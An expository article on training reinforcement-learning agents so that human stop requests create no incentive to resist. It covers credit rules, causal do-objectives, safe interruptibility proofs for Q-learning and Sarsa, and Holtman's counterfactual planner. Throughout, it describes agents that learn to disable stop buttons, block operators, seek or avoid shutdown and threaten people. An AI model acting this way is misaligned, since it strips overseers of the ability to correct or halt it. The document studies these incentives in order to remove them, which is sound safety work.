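# Training agents as if the stop request had no effect: credit rules for interrupted reinforcement learning

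## Why an interrupted episode needs a credit rule

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. People who run such an agent usually want to be able to stop it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists interruptibility among its principles, meaning that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse what an agent does, and that the agent cannot tamper with the mechanism they use. Building this mechanism is easier than training an agent that does not learn to avoid deactivation, which *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes as the real challenge.

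The problem comes from the training data. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, describe a robot that earns reward for doing its task and occasionally tries a random action. An operator sometimes presses a stop button to keep it from doing harm. On one trial, a random action happens to block the operator's way to the button. That trial runs longer and earns more reward, so training may favour blocking the button from then on. The robot doesn't need to know what the button is for or have a sensor that detects it. Locking a door or disabling the operator would lengthen trials too.

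In their small simulated grid world, Riedl and Harrison also tested an agent trained without any stops. The agent gained 10 points for each step on a target cell and lost 1 for each step on any other cell, and it earned 9,967 points per 1,000-step trial. When a simulated human began pressing the button after training, the total fell to 5,655, and the agent did nothing to prevent it. Losing reward does not by itself make an agent resist being stopped, but learning from the loss can. How an agent learns from it depends on the credit rule, the part of a learning algorithm that sets the target return or value for training each logged action.

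### Returns, policies and values

At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (a number, possibly negative) and arrives in a new state. A run from start to finish is an episode, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent's aim is a high return: the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the return from step t is

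Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + … = rₜ + γ Gₜ₊₁

The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and follows the policy after that. An agent with accurate estimates of Q for the best policy can act well just by picking the action with the highest Q in each state.

The learner corrects these estimates using logged steps. Each update moves one estimate slightly towards a number called its value target. For an action that earned reward r and led to state s′, a common target is r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is some next action. The Q in that target is the learner's own current estimate, which stands in for rewards it has not observed. This substitution is called bootstrapping. On-policy algorithms such as Sarsa set a′ to the action the agent took next, so they learn the value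 of the policy that produced the data, including any disturbances. Off-policy algorithms learn the value of one policy from data produced by another. Q-learning, the standard example, sets a′ to the action with the highest current estimate, even if the agent did something else.

An episode ends when the agent enters a terminal state, and by convention the return after that point is zero. This is correct for a finished game of chess. But if the software handles a human's stop request by ending the episode, the same convention sets the reward the agent would have gone on to receive to zero, and the learning algorithm cannot distinguish that zero from one that reflects the task itself.

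Using a discount factor of γ amounts to assuming that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at the next step. That chance doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the agent can't gain by trying to reduce it. But if an action can prevent a stop, the zero rewards that follow the stop are credited only to the actions that allow it, so the agent can gain by preventing it.

### Conditioning and intervening

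*Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses sailors and scurvy to explain the difference between selecting cases and changing them. The conditional probability P(health | fruit) is the probability of health among sailors who happened to eat fruit. The interventional probability P(health | do(fruit)) is the probability of health if the whole crew had to eat it. The do-operator, do(…), comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation and marks a value that someone has set from outside. Suppose fruit went mostly to officers, who also slept in drier bunks. The fruit-eaters would then be healthier partly because of the bunks, so giving fruit to the whole crew would help less than the conditional probability suggests.

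The same operator can express what a designer wants from an agent that people can stop. A stop request is a human's signal that the agent should halt or hand over control. The stop effect is what the request does: it replaces the agent's action or ends the episode. A step at which this happens is an interruption. The do-objective scores a policy π by

J(π) = E[ G₀ | π, do(no stop effect) ],

its expected return in a world where an intervention has removed the stop effect. There is more than one way to specify that intervention, but the purpose is the same in each: where stops change nothing, preventing one gains nothing, and whatever the prevention costs is a plain loss. In the real world the stop still works. The objective concerns only which actions training should favour.

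Orseau and Armstrong named a closely related property safe interruptibility in their 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*. A safely interruptible learner ends up behaving in the way that would be optimal if it were never interrupted again, even though people interrupt it during training. They argue that the problem with an ordinary learner is that it treats human interventions as part of the task, when they are external to it.

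### The gate example

An agent chooses once between two actions, Direct and Disable. Direct leads to a gate, where a stop arrives with probability 1/2, independently of everything else. The agent then receives a reward of 10 if the run continues and 0 if it is stopped. Disable gives a reward of −1, switches the stop button off and then gives a reward of 10. There is no discounting.

If the software counts a stop as an ordinary ending worth 0, Direct is worth ½ · 10 + ½ · 0 = 5 and Disable is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The learner's estimate for Direct settles around 5 because it averages the two outcomes. Suppose the estimate is 5 and each update moves it a tenth of the way to the target. A run that continues raises it to 5.5, a stopped run lowers it to 4.5, and these equally likely changes cancel on average. The target for Disable is always 9, so training favours switching the button off.

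This can happen even when stops are infrequent. If a stop arrives with probability p, Direct is worth 10(1 − p), which is less than 9 whenever p exceeds 1/10. Training then assigns a higher value to actions that make interruptions less likely, and this difference in value is a stop-avoiding incentive.

If an intervention removes the effect of the stop, every Direct run passes the gate and earns 10. Disable still earns 9, because the agent loses 1 for protecting itself against a stop that no longer has any effect.

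| How the stop counts | Direct | Disable | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary ending worth 0 | 5 | 9 | Disable |
| Not at all: an intervention removes the stop effect | 10 | 9 | Direct |

The margin of 1 comes entirely from the reward lost by choosing Disable. Without that loss, both actions would score 10 under the do-objective, and the agent would be indifferent. The do-objective removes the agent's reason to disable the button but adds no reason against doing so.

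Scoring stopped runs as zero can also encourage an agent to seek stops. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, observe that if shutdown means a return of 0, an agent can gain by avoiding shutdown or causing it, unless the future reward it expects is exactly zero. If runs past the gate lost 10 instead of earning 10, a stop would spare the agent that loss, and training would produce a stop-seeking incentive, meaning a higher value for actions that make interruptions more likely.

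Leike and colleagues built the off-switch environment, which is similar to the gate example but larger. An agent walks through a grid to a goal worth 50 and loses 1 per step. On the way it must cross a tile that, half the time, freezes it for the rest of the episode, which can last 100 steps. A button off the direct path disables the tile. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the returns for uninterrupted runs as 42 for the direct route, which takes 8 steps, and 38 for the route that includes the button, which takes 12. A frozen run that lasts the full 100 steps returns −100, so the direct route averages −29 when frozen runs are included. As in the gate example, the direct route scores higher than the alternative when interrupted runs are left out and lower when they are counted.

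Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms there. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, which is off-policy in the form they used, did not. The environment and rewards were the same for both, so the difference came from the algorithms. The result is narrow because it comes from one grid, excludes the worst quarter of 20 training runs, and depended on a small change to what Rainbow recorded as the agent's action when the tile overrode it.

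Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, also found an incentive to avoid being stopped, in a grid with a 90% chance of shutdown. Some agents were trained by a standard method and could not refuse a shutdown request. When only the official shutdown channel was active, these agents pushed the button that prevents such requests in about 80% of 64 training runs. Agents that could refuse mostly did so and left the button alone. Hudson had first trained all the agents on example paths, some of which went through the buttons, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how readily an agent would find the detour on its own.

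Penalizing the agent for touching the button would work in a grid where everyone can see the button. Hudson objects that designers cannot list every way of preventing a stop, either because there are too many or because the agent finds ones that people have missed. In the gate example, all such actions get their advantage from Direct being undervalued at 5. A credit rule that corrects that value removes the advantage of them all, including those nobody has thought of.

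### What the log leaves out

The log of a stopped run contains only the starting state, the action Direct, and the stop. It does not contain the 10 that the run would have earned. That missing value is a counterfactual, a fact about what would have happened in this particular run, and Deng and colleagues note that collecting counterfactual data is generally impossible.

The do-objective requires slightly less, since it needs only an average over runs. In principle, an overseer could measure that average by disconnecting the switch and letting the agent run, but an overseer with good reasons for the stops would be unlikely to agree to that.

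In the gate example, the stop falls at random, so the Direct runs that got through are a fair sample of all Direct runs, and their average is 10. Conditioning on "no stop" therefore gives the same result as intervening to remove the stop. The two results can differ once the overseer stops some runs for a reason. Leike and colleagues score their off-switch environment by conditioning, counting reward only on uninterrupted episodes. They warn that this is an imperfect approximation of safe interruptibility and could introduce a bias if used as a training objective.

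A designer has to choose among a few ways of handling the missing continuation. The designer can leave it out, either by dropping the stopped run or by using an algorithm whose updates skip the interruption, though Orseau and Armstrong caution that removing interrupted histories is itself likely to bias learning. Another option is to estimate it by bootstrapping from the learner's own value estimate at the moment of the stop. Riedl and Harrison simulate it by having their agent continue in a virtual copy of its environment while the operator controls the real machine. The designer can also replace it, for example with a compensatory reward meant to cancel what the stop took away. Freezing the learner at the moment of the stop does not avoid this choice, Riedl and Harrison point out, because a trial that ends there has still collected less reward than one that continued.

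Whether a credit rule works depends on what values its estimates converge to and whether those values rank the actions as the do-objective does. In the gate example, a rule can get the values wrong and still rank the actions correctly. Suppose a rule credits each stopped run with x. Its estimate for Direct then converges to 5 + x/2, which is the faulty 5 when x = 0 and the correct 10 only when x = 10. But any x above 8 puts Direct ahead of Disable, so a rule with x = 9 favours the right action even though it values Direct at 9.5.

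That lucky result depends on how much reward the agent loses by choosing Disable. If the loss is 0.4 instead of 1, Disable is worth 9.6, which is more than the mistaken value of 9.5 but still less than the true value of 10. Setting x too high causes a different problem. If x is above 10, a stopped run is worth more than a completed one, so the agent gains from any action that causes a stop and loses little reward.

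An agent's behavior is a poor guide to what its values converge to. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on a text version of the off-switch grid, without any training on it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden safety measure, close to the 42 for an undisturbed walk to the goal. Çağatan and Zhao read its runs and found that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. It walked straight onto the tile and, when it was shut down, concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

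## Which intervention the objective makes

In the gate example, how an intervention removes the stop effect hardly matters, because the stop happens by chance and its only consequence is the lost reward. In practice, stops have causes and side effects. Suppose an agent runs a machine that sometimes develops a hidden fault, and the agent earns less if it keeps running the faulty machine. An overseer notices something odd, walks to the stop button and presses it, which halts the agent and sets off an alarm.

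Let B be 1 if someone presses the button and 0 otherwise, and let E be 1 if the stop takes effect and 0 otherwise. The chain of causes is

fault → overseer walks to the button → B → E → lost reward

with the alarm branching off at B. A designer can cut this chain at B or at E, or can leave it whole and pay the agent for what it lost.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses shutdown with structural causal models, which give "cutting" an exact meaning. In such a model, each variable has a function that computes it from its causes and its own random input. The intervention do(V = v) replaces the function for V with the constant v and leaves the other functions and the random inputs unchanged, so it can change only V and the variables downstream of it.

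### Removing the request

The no-request objective cuts the chain at B:

J_request(π) = E[ G₀ | π, do(B = 0) ]

The alarm is downstream of the button, so it never sounds. The fault and the overseer's walk to the button are upstream, so both remain as common as before, but the button will not go down when the overseer tries to press it.

The AI Alignment Forum post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* considers people who resort to bombs when the button fails. It describes telling them in advance not to do so as a brittle and unrealistic remedy, and attributes the problem to the AI's "weird beliefs" about how button presses relate to people's intentions and behaviour. If such reactions reduce the agent's reward, the agent again has a reason to keep people away from the button.

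Conditioning on B = 0 avoids the strange scene because it selects runs in which nobody pressed the button and the overseer mostly stayed put. But the fault is rarer in those runs than in runs overall, whereas intervening on the button doesn't change how often the fault occurs.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, show when an ordinary reward can produce the conditional version. They call the goal effective disbelief: the agent behaves as if some event Z could never happen. Such an agent values a policy at E[G | not Z]. Compare an agent with accurate beliefs that receives a constant c whenever Z happens and its normal return otherwise. It values the policy at

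P(Z) · c + P(not Z) · E[G | not Z]

If the policy cannot affect P(Z), the first term is the same for every policy and the second is a fixed multiple of E[G | not Z]. Both agents then rank policies the same way for any value of c.

The gate example violates that condition because Disable lowers the chance of a stop from 1/2 to 0. With c = 0, the constant-reward agent prefers Disable, whereas conditioning on no stop favours Direct. If Disable didn't work and a stop arrived half the time after either action, the values would be 5 + c/2 for Direct and 4.5 + c/2 for Disable, so the agent would prefer Direct for every c.

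Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a way to restore the condition, called the policy counterfactual. It replaces the event Z with whether Z would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy. In the gate example, if Direct is the default, a run counts as stopped whenever Direct would have met a stop. Direct then scores 5, while Disable scores 9 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 4. Direct's margin of 1 is the same as under the do-objective, even though half the runs still count as stopped. Removing the agent's influence over whether a run counts as stopped is enough to remove the incentive to avoid stops.

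A related proposal, causal indifference, scores the agent in two worlds at once. In the notation used here, Carey and Everitt write it as

E[ Rᴺ | do(B = 0) ] + E[ Rˢ | do(B = 1) ]

where Rᴺ is the reward for the task and Rˢ the reward for shutting down properly. The agent cannot gain by making either world more likely, so it has no reason to influence the button. The second term gives it a reason to be ready for a request, which J_request lacks.

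### Removing the effect

The no-effect objective cuts the chain one link later:

J_effect(π) = E[ G₀ | π, do(E = 0) ]

Here the press registers and the alarm sounds, but the agent carries on working. Orseau and Armstrong build their definition of safe interruptibility on this version, treating the interruption as part of the agent. After a stop request, a separate interruption policy takes over with a probability governed by a parameter θ, and otherwise the agent's own policy continues. They stress that θ describes how likely a press is to take effect, not how likely a human is to press the button. Setting θ to 0 therefore removes the effect of the stop request but leaves the button, the press and the person in the environment.

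The alarm can make the two objectives favor different actions. Suppose its noise slows the work down, so that a run with the alarm on earns 7 past the gate instead of 10. Under J_request the alarm never sounds, and Direct is worth 10. Under J_effect it sounds in half the Direct runs, so Direct is worth ½ · 10 + ½ · 7 = 8.5. Disable prevents the press and is still worth 9. An agent trained perfectly on J_effect would therefore disable the button to avoid the noise, and it would do so whenever the alarm reduced a run's reward by more than 2.

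J_effect is also hard to estimate. If every press works, the log contains no run in which someone pressed the button and the agent kept going. Such data can't show how much reward a working agent would have lost because of the alarm, or how the overseer would have reacted to being ignored. Orseau and Armstrong's scheme keeps θ below 1 during learning, so that the agent can still explore, and lets it rise towards 1. Some presses therefore fail and supply the missing runs, but an overseer who needs every press to work can't collect data this way.

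### Holtman's two worlds

An agent that plans with a learned model can compute J_effect without waiting for presses to fail. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes such an agent. The agent acts and gathers data in the learning world, and it chooses each action using a separate planning world, which is a model it builds for that purpose.

1. In the learning world, the agent takes an action and the state changes. The agent adds the old state, the action and the new state to a record.
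2. A machine learning component uses the record to fit a prediction function L, which gives the probability of each next state after a given state and action.
3. At every time step the agent builds a new planning world. It begins in the current state, uses L to predict what happens next and scores the results with the designer's reward function.
4. The agent works out the policy with the highest expected reward in the planning world. It then performs that policy's first action in the learning world.

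Holtman then adds safety interlocks, which are mechanisms that stop a machine under set conditions. The learning world gets an extra variable for the operating mode, which is either "go" or "stop". The mode switches permanently to "stop" if someone presses the emergency button, if the agent runs past a time limit, or if a planning world's expected reward exceeds a ceiling, which Holtman takes as a sign that the agent has become too powerful. In stop mode the agent performs a null action at every step, whatever the planner recommends.

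The planning world has no operating mode. The planner may well predict a state in which someone has pressed the button, but the planner's later actions still go ahead as usual in that prediction. It therefore loses nothing from the press, and guarding the button would only take time from the task. So in the gate example the planner picks Direct, and the stop still works in the learning world.

This depends on L not learning the effect of the stop, which Holtman's design achieves by acting on the agent's output. When the interlock triggers, the record shows a null action and its result, which would be the same in an environment without a button. If the button instead jammed the robot's arm, the record would show commands to move followed by no movement. L would then learn that commands have no effect when the button is pressed, and the planning world would again include the effect of the stop.

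Holtman draws this counterfactual as two diagrams, one for each world. He doesn't use Pearl's do notation because he finds it poorly suited to counterfactual worlds as complex as his, though he regards the underlying mathematics as the same. In the terms used here, leaving the operating mode out of the planning world amounts to do(E = 0). The diagrams also show that the planning world starts afresh at each step and runs on learned predictions, two changes that a single do-expression would not show.

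The planner can still have what Holtman calls indirect incentives to control the button. In his example, an agent rewarded for making paperclips might plan to threaten people into helping, and if its model of them is accurate, it may predict that threats work better once it has blocked their access to the button. The people in the planning world also find that their safety devices do nothing. In Holtman's earlier simulations of a related agent, whose reward function people could update through a terminal, the simulated people physically attacked the agent because their terminal did not work. A planner that expects such a fight may prepare for it. Holtman claims only to have removed the direct incentive, which comes from the reward lost when the agent is stopped.

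A model-free learner such as Q-learning has value estimates but no L, so there is no predicted future from which a designer could delete the interlock. Holtman notes that one could in theory reward such a learner for choosing the planner's action, but that training might take impractically long. He prefers specific adaptations, which he calls "very straightforward" for the agent with interlocks, though he doesn't set out a procedure. His claim is plausible if the stop overrides a few actions and the log then continues, but less so if the stop ends the episode, because the log then doesn't show what would have happened next.

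### What this episode would have earned

A designer might want a value for one particular logged run. Given everything that happened in it, including the stop, how much would it have earned without the stop? Write G(E = 0) for the return of the same run, with the same random inputs, once an intervention has set E to 0. The episode-level value is

V_episode(e) = E[ G(E = 0) | e ]

where e is the logged episode. Carey and Everitt's definition of a counterfactual shows how to compute it in principle. Take all the settings of the random inputs that would have produced exactly this log, and weight them by their probability. Rerun the model with each setting, holding E at 0, and average the returns.

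In a stopped run, the alarm sounded and the overseer walked to the button, so the calculation includes both events. The fault is more likely than usual, because the overseer's decision to stop the run is evidence of it.

To compare this with the no-effect value, let s be everything the agent's state records just before a possible stop, including the action it has chosen, and let p be the chance of a stop there. From that point on,

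E[ G(E = 0) | s ] = p · E[ G(E = 0) | s, stop ] + (1 − p) · E[ G(E = 0) | s, no stop ]

The left side is the no-effect value of s. The first expectation on the right is the average episode-level value of the runs that the overseer stopped in s. If we ignore the alarm for now, and the stop depends only on what s records and on chance unrelated to later reward, then knowing that a stop occurred gives no further information about the run. Both expectations on the right then equal the left side. This is true in the gate example, where the stops are random.

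The two differ when something outside s affects both the stop and the later reward. If the overseer can see the fault and the agent cannot, the runs that the overseer stops would have earned less on average than the runs it lets continue. Giving the agent a sensor that detects the fault would remove this difference, because s would then record the reason for the stop. An alarm that affects reward also creates a difference, even when the stops are random. In the earlier example, a stopped run would have earned 7 with the stop effect removed, while the average over all Direct runs was 8.5.

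The equation also implies that if a credit rule could give each stopped run its episode-level value and each completed run its actual return, the average would be exactly the no-effect value, even with a hidden fault. A rule that instead gives stopped runs the average for their state would overvalue s if the overseer mostly stops bad runs, because the completed runs are already better than average.

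### Leaving the stop in place and paying for it

The last option leaves the stop effect alone and changes the agent's reward:

J_payment(π) = E[ G₀ + C | π ]

The credit C is zero unless a stop takes effect. After a stop, it equals the reward the agent could have expected from continuing minus the reward it can expect now. This follows Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward, which they designed for an agent that must switch reward functions without resisting the change in advance. In the gate example, C is 10 − 0 = 10 after a stop, so Direct is worth 10 whether or not a stop arrives.

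In this setting, the stop button always works. When the alarm sounds, the agent halts, which limits the damage from the fault. The counterfactual is part of the estimate of how much reward the agent would have received by continuing, so how the credit accounts for the fault depends on whether that estimate uses the stop as evidence of the fault.

In the version that Carey and Everitt analyse, the payment is a difference between two averages, E[G | B = 0] − E[G | B = 1]. Adding it to every run with a stop request gives

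P(B = 0) · E[G | B = 0] + P(B = 1) · ( E[G | B = 1] + E[G | B = 0] − E[G | B = 1] ) = E[G | B = 0]

The agent pursues the return conditional on no stop request, which is computed only from runs where no request occurred, not from an intervention on the request. If an overseer requests a stop in the bad runs, those runs are left out and the policy looks better than it is.

| Objective | Alarm | Person who walks to the button | Hidden fault |
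|---|---|---|---|
| No request: do(B = 0) | Never sounds | Finds that the button will not go down | As common as in reality, with no request to warn of it |
| No effect: do(E = 0) | Sounds while the agent works on | Presses and sees the agent carry on | As common as in reality, and a request can warn of it |
| This episode without its stop | Sounds if it did in the log | Acts as in the log up to the stop | More likely in a stopped run |
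| Stop plus payment | Sounds, and the agent halts | Presses and the agent halts | The stop limits the damage; the estimate sets the payment |

### What the target should be

Philosophers working on shutdown usually start from the behaviour they want. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, treats Elliott Thornley's 2024 formulation as a leading one: the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The do-objective addresses the second and third requirements.

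Thornley also proved a theorem about agents that can make a button press more likely, make it less likely, or leave the button alone. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers its prospects without a press to its prospects with one will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of the manipulation, not the manipulation itself. The theorem helps explain why the alarm matters, because removing the stop effect makes the two prospects equal only if the press has no other consequences. If the press also sets off an alarm that reduces reward, the agent again prefers no press and has an incentive to prevent one.

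Thorstad argues that the shutdown problem should be defined relative to circumstances, because different responses to shutdown are desirable in different situations. In his version, the agent should shut down on request in circumstances C, should not try to prevent requests in C, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. He drops the ban on causing requests, since it might be good for an agent about to do something catastrophic to encourage one. For arguments about existential risk, he takes C to be the circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

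One could make the do-objective relative in the same way, by removing the stop effect only in C:

J_C(π) = E[ G₀ | π, do(E = 0 in C) ]

Ordinary scoring would apply outside C, so if the gate lay outside C, the agent would again learn to switch the button off. If the agent switches the button off in a harmless situation, it is still off when a dangerous one arrives. C would therefore have to include every earlier moment at which the agent could disable the button. A training system would also have to be able to identify C from a log, which it could not do if C were defined as the situations that "would lead to catastrophe".

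The broad objective gives up some performance for safety, a loss Thorstad calls a safety tax. He makes this criticism of a different proposal, by Cullen and colleagues, which trains agents to have no preference between histories of different lengths. In his example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and the agent can collect more coins in the longer game. The trained agent chooses between the two lengths at random, however many coins the longer game offers. An agent trained on the do-objective wouldn't randomise, but it can also lose a lot of reward. In the real gate example, where stops work, it chooses Direct and earns 5 on average when it could have earned 9. If the reward past the gate were 1,000, it would earn 500 when it could have earned 999.

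Whether that drawback is acceptable depends partly on why people stop the agent. At the gate, the stops are random and protect nobody. Thorstad's argument concerns stops made for a reason. His dog would rather eat what it finds in the street, but once he asks the dog to drop it, the dog would rather do so. Similarly, he argues that a shutdown request is credible evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about the harm may then want to stop.

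Under J_effect, the stop request still occurs in the scored world, so training can teach the agent to halt on its own if it can observe the request and the reward falls when the fault does damage. The scored world under J_request never contains a successful request, so the agent has no reason to learn what one means.

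## What off-policy learners are proved to ignore

Holtman's planner deletes the stop from its predictions, which a learner with no model of its environment cannot do. Orseau and Armstrong proved that some of these learners still learn the best policy under J_effect while people keep interrupting them. Q-learning does this without modification, provided the stop works in a particular way and sometimes fails.

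Their example is a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, because carrying matters more. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, which gives it a reward of 0. Going outside therefore yields an average reward of ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5, less than the reward for sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, even though people intervened because of the rain and still considered carrying more important.

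### The stop as a change of policy

Because Orseau and Armstrong treat the interruption as part of the agent, the robot in the log appears to have decided to stop carrying boxes. Their scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function I(s) gives the probability that an interruption should begin in state s. It might be 1 when a sensor finds the robot at the edge of a cliff, or when an operator sends a signal by remote control.
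- The bound θ, between 0 and 1, scales that probability down, so that an interruption begins with probability θ · I(s).
- The interruption policy σ chooses the actions while the interruption lasts, such as stepping back from the cliff or standing still.

If π is the agent's own policy, the actions that take place follow a mixture of the two:

π_θ(a | s) = θ I(s) · σ(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) · π(a | s)

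With I(s) = 1 and θ = 0.9, the interruption policy chooses the action nine times in ten and the agent chooses it the rest of the time. A designer can wrap any policy this way, but the difficulty is what the agent learns from the resulting data.

The formal definition of safe interruptibility compares two ways of continuing from the same history. Let hₜ be everything that has happened up to step t under π_θ, interruptions included. Let V(π, hₜ) be the expected discounted return if the agent follows its own policy π from then on and nobody interrupts it again, and let V*(hₜ) be the highest return that any policy could expect under the same condition. The learner is safely interruptible if

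V*(hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

with probability 1. This has to hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy, with some sequence of bounds θ that rises to 1. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero. Neither version requires the agent to have earned as much as an uninterrupted agent would have, since interruptions may have left it in a worse position. It only has to make the best of the position it is in.

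### An agent that stays away from the stop

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state environment to show what goes wrong if one instead seeks the policy that earns the most given that interruptions will continue. The discount factor is 0.5. In the first state, action a earns 1 and leads to the second state, while action b earns 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. Interruptions happen only in the second state, where a again earns 1 but an interruption forces b, which earns 0.

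Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, which is the best possible. With interruptions, the first step still earns 1, the second is worth ½ · (1 − θ), and all later steps together add at most ¼ + ⅛ + … = ½. The total is therefore at most 2 − θ/2. If θ is 0.5 or more, the total is below 1.75, because interruptions also reduce the later rewards. Always choosing b is worth 0.9 · 2 = 1.8 whatever θ is.

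An agent that maximises its return under interruption therefore chooses b, stays in the first state and is never stopped. It gives up 0.1 per step to do so, much as the agent in the gate example gives up 1 to disable the button. Its policy is worth 1.8 from a state where 2 is possible. Further experience never closes this gap, and the policy fails even the weaker definition.

### The one term that differs

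Q-learning and Sarsa both update the estimate for the action that took place. With a learning rate α, the update is

Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← (1 − α) Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α · target

and the targets differ only in which action they use for the next state.

| Algorithm | Target | Next action | Safely interruptible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | rₜ + γ maxₐ′ Q(sₜ₊₁, a′) | The one with the highest estimate | Yes |
| Sarsa | rₜ + γ Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) | The one that took place | No |
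| Safe Sarsa | rₜ + γ Q(sₜ₊₁, a′) | A fresh draw from the agent's own policy | Yes |

We can see the effect in the gate example by treating the gate as its own state. There the agent can choose Go, which earns 10, but a stop forces it to choose Wait, which earns 0. Either action ends the run. Both algorithms learn that Go is worth 10 and Wait is worth 0, because the reward for each action is the same whether or not a stop forced it. They differ on the value of Direct, the action that leads to the gate. Q-learning's target for Direct is the larger of the two values, 10, even when a stop forces Wait. Sarsa's target is 10 in half the runs and 0 in the other half, so its estimate settles at 5. Since Disable is worth 9, Sarsa learns to disable the button and Q-learning does not.

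Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning's policy satisfies the stronger definition if the agent keeps exploring enough. They use the two-state environment to prove that Sarsa fails. Sarsa's estimates converge to the values of the interrupted policy, so as θ approaches 1, the upper limit on the value of a falls towards 1.5, while the value of b stays at 1.8. Safe Sarsa, their modified version, ignores the action that the interruption forced and draws another from the agent's own policy. That draw includes some random exploration, but as this fades over time, the estimates converge to the same values as Q-learning's.

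Safe Sarsa still learns the value of the agent's own current policy, which usually marks a method as on-policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021) therefore conclude in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not predict whether it ignores a changed action.

### Why the limit matches the do-objective

In the limit, Q-learning's estimates satisfy

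Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

for every state and action, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that a leads from s to s′. Nothing in this equation refers to θ, to the initiation function or to the interruption policy. A stop changes how often the log contains a given action in a given state. It does not change the reward or the next state that follow once that action has taken place.

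The intervention do(E = 0) sets θ to 0 and leaves r and P unchanged. The best action values under this intervention satisfy the same equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1. The two sets of values are therefore equal for every state and action, including states that the agent rarely reaches because a stop usually intervenes first. Choosing the highest-valued action in every state then gives the best policy under J_effect.

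Sarsa's equation has a different last term. In place of the maximum it has

θ I(s′) · Σₐ′ σ(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) + (1 − θ I(s′)) · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

which is the average over interrupted and uninterrupted continuations. The two equations coincide when θ = 0.

Q-learning also has the same weakness as J_effect. The button press and its side effects are part of the environment, so they remain in P and r. If the press sets off an alarm that reduces the reward enough, the learner still learns to disable the button. The theorem covers only the loss of control during the stop.

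### How slowly the stop may become reliable

These results depend on the agent trying every action in every state infinitely often. If every stop worked, an agent that always met a stop at the gate would never take Go, and its estimate for Go would stay at its initial value. So θ has to stay below 1 during learning.

The chance ε that the agent explores by acting at random must go to zero so that the agent eventually uses what it has learned. The chance 1 − θ that a stop fails must also go to zero so that the stop becomes reliable. Some actions happen only when the agent explores and a stop fails at the same time, because they are neither what the interruption policy would select nor the action the agent currently rates highest. With m available actions, the chance of any given action on one visit to a state is at least ε(1 − θ)/m.

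Orseau and Armstrong give a schedule that works. On the nth visit to a state,

ε = c/√n and 1 − θ = c′/√n

with both constants above 0 and at most 1. The chance of trying any given action is then at least cc′/(mn). The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, which guarantees infinitely many tries. If both probabilities fell as 1/n instead, their product would fall as 1/n². The sum of those terms is finite, and the agent would eventually stop trying such an action.

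The sum grows without limit, but very slowly. In a grid with four moves and both constants at 1, an action that needs both a random choice and a failed stop is tried between three and four times, on average, in the first million visits to its state. By then about one stop in 1,000 still fails. In the other schedule, which depends on the total number of steps t, the probabilities of a random choice and a failed stop both fall as 1/log t. With the constants at 1, about 7% of stops still fail after a million steps, and reaching 1% takes more than 10⁴³ steps. A smaller c′ makes the stop more reliable from the start but reduces exploration in the same proportion.

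Orseau and Armstrong provide formulas for the schedule, so Riedl and Harrison's objection that users must find it by experiment is a little unfair. But the proof works for any constants in the permitted range, so it doesn't help in choosing values for a machine that has to learn within a year. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

The slowness also affects algorithms that don't store their values in a table. Orseau and Armstrong study an idealised agent that no computer could run, which learns to act well in any deterministic environment a program could generate. The agent explores in bursts. In its original form, it started a burst at step t with probability 1/t, so θ could rise only as 1 − 1/log(log t), and 38% of stops would still fail after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong make the bursts more frequent, which allows the 1/log t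 schedule, and prove that the modified agent satisfies the weaker definition.

### What the theorem assumes about the task

For Q-learning, the proof assumes a finite set of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A robot at the bottom of a cliff usually can't get back to the top. Even if it could, the exploration condition would require it to step off the edge repeatedly, whenever a stop failed. A simulator can undo the fall with a reset, so the assumption causes no problem there, but on a physical machine it means the proof doesn't cover irreversible accidents, which are among the best reasons for having a stop button.

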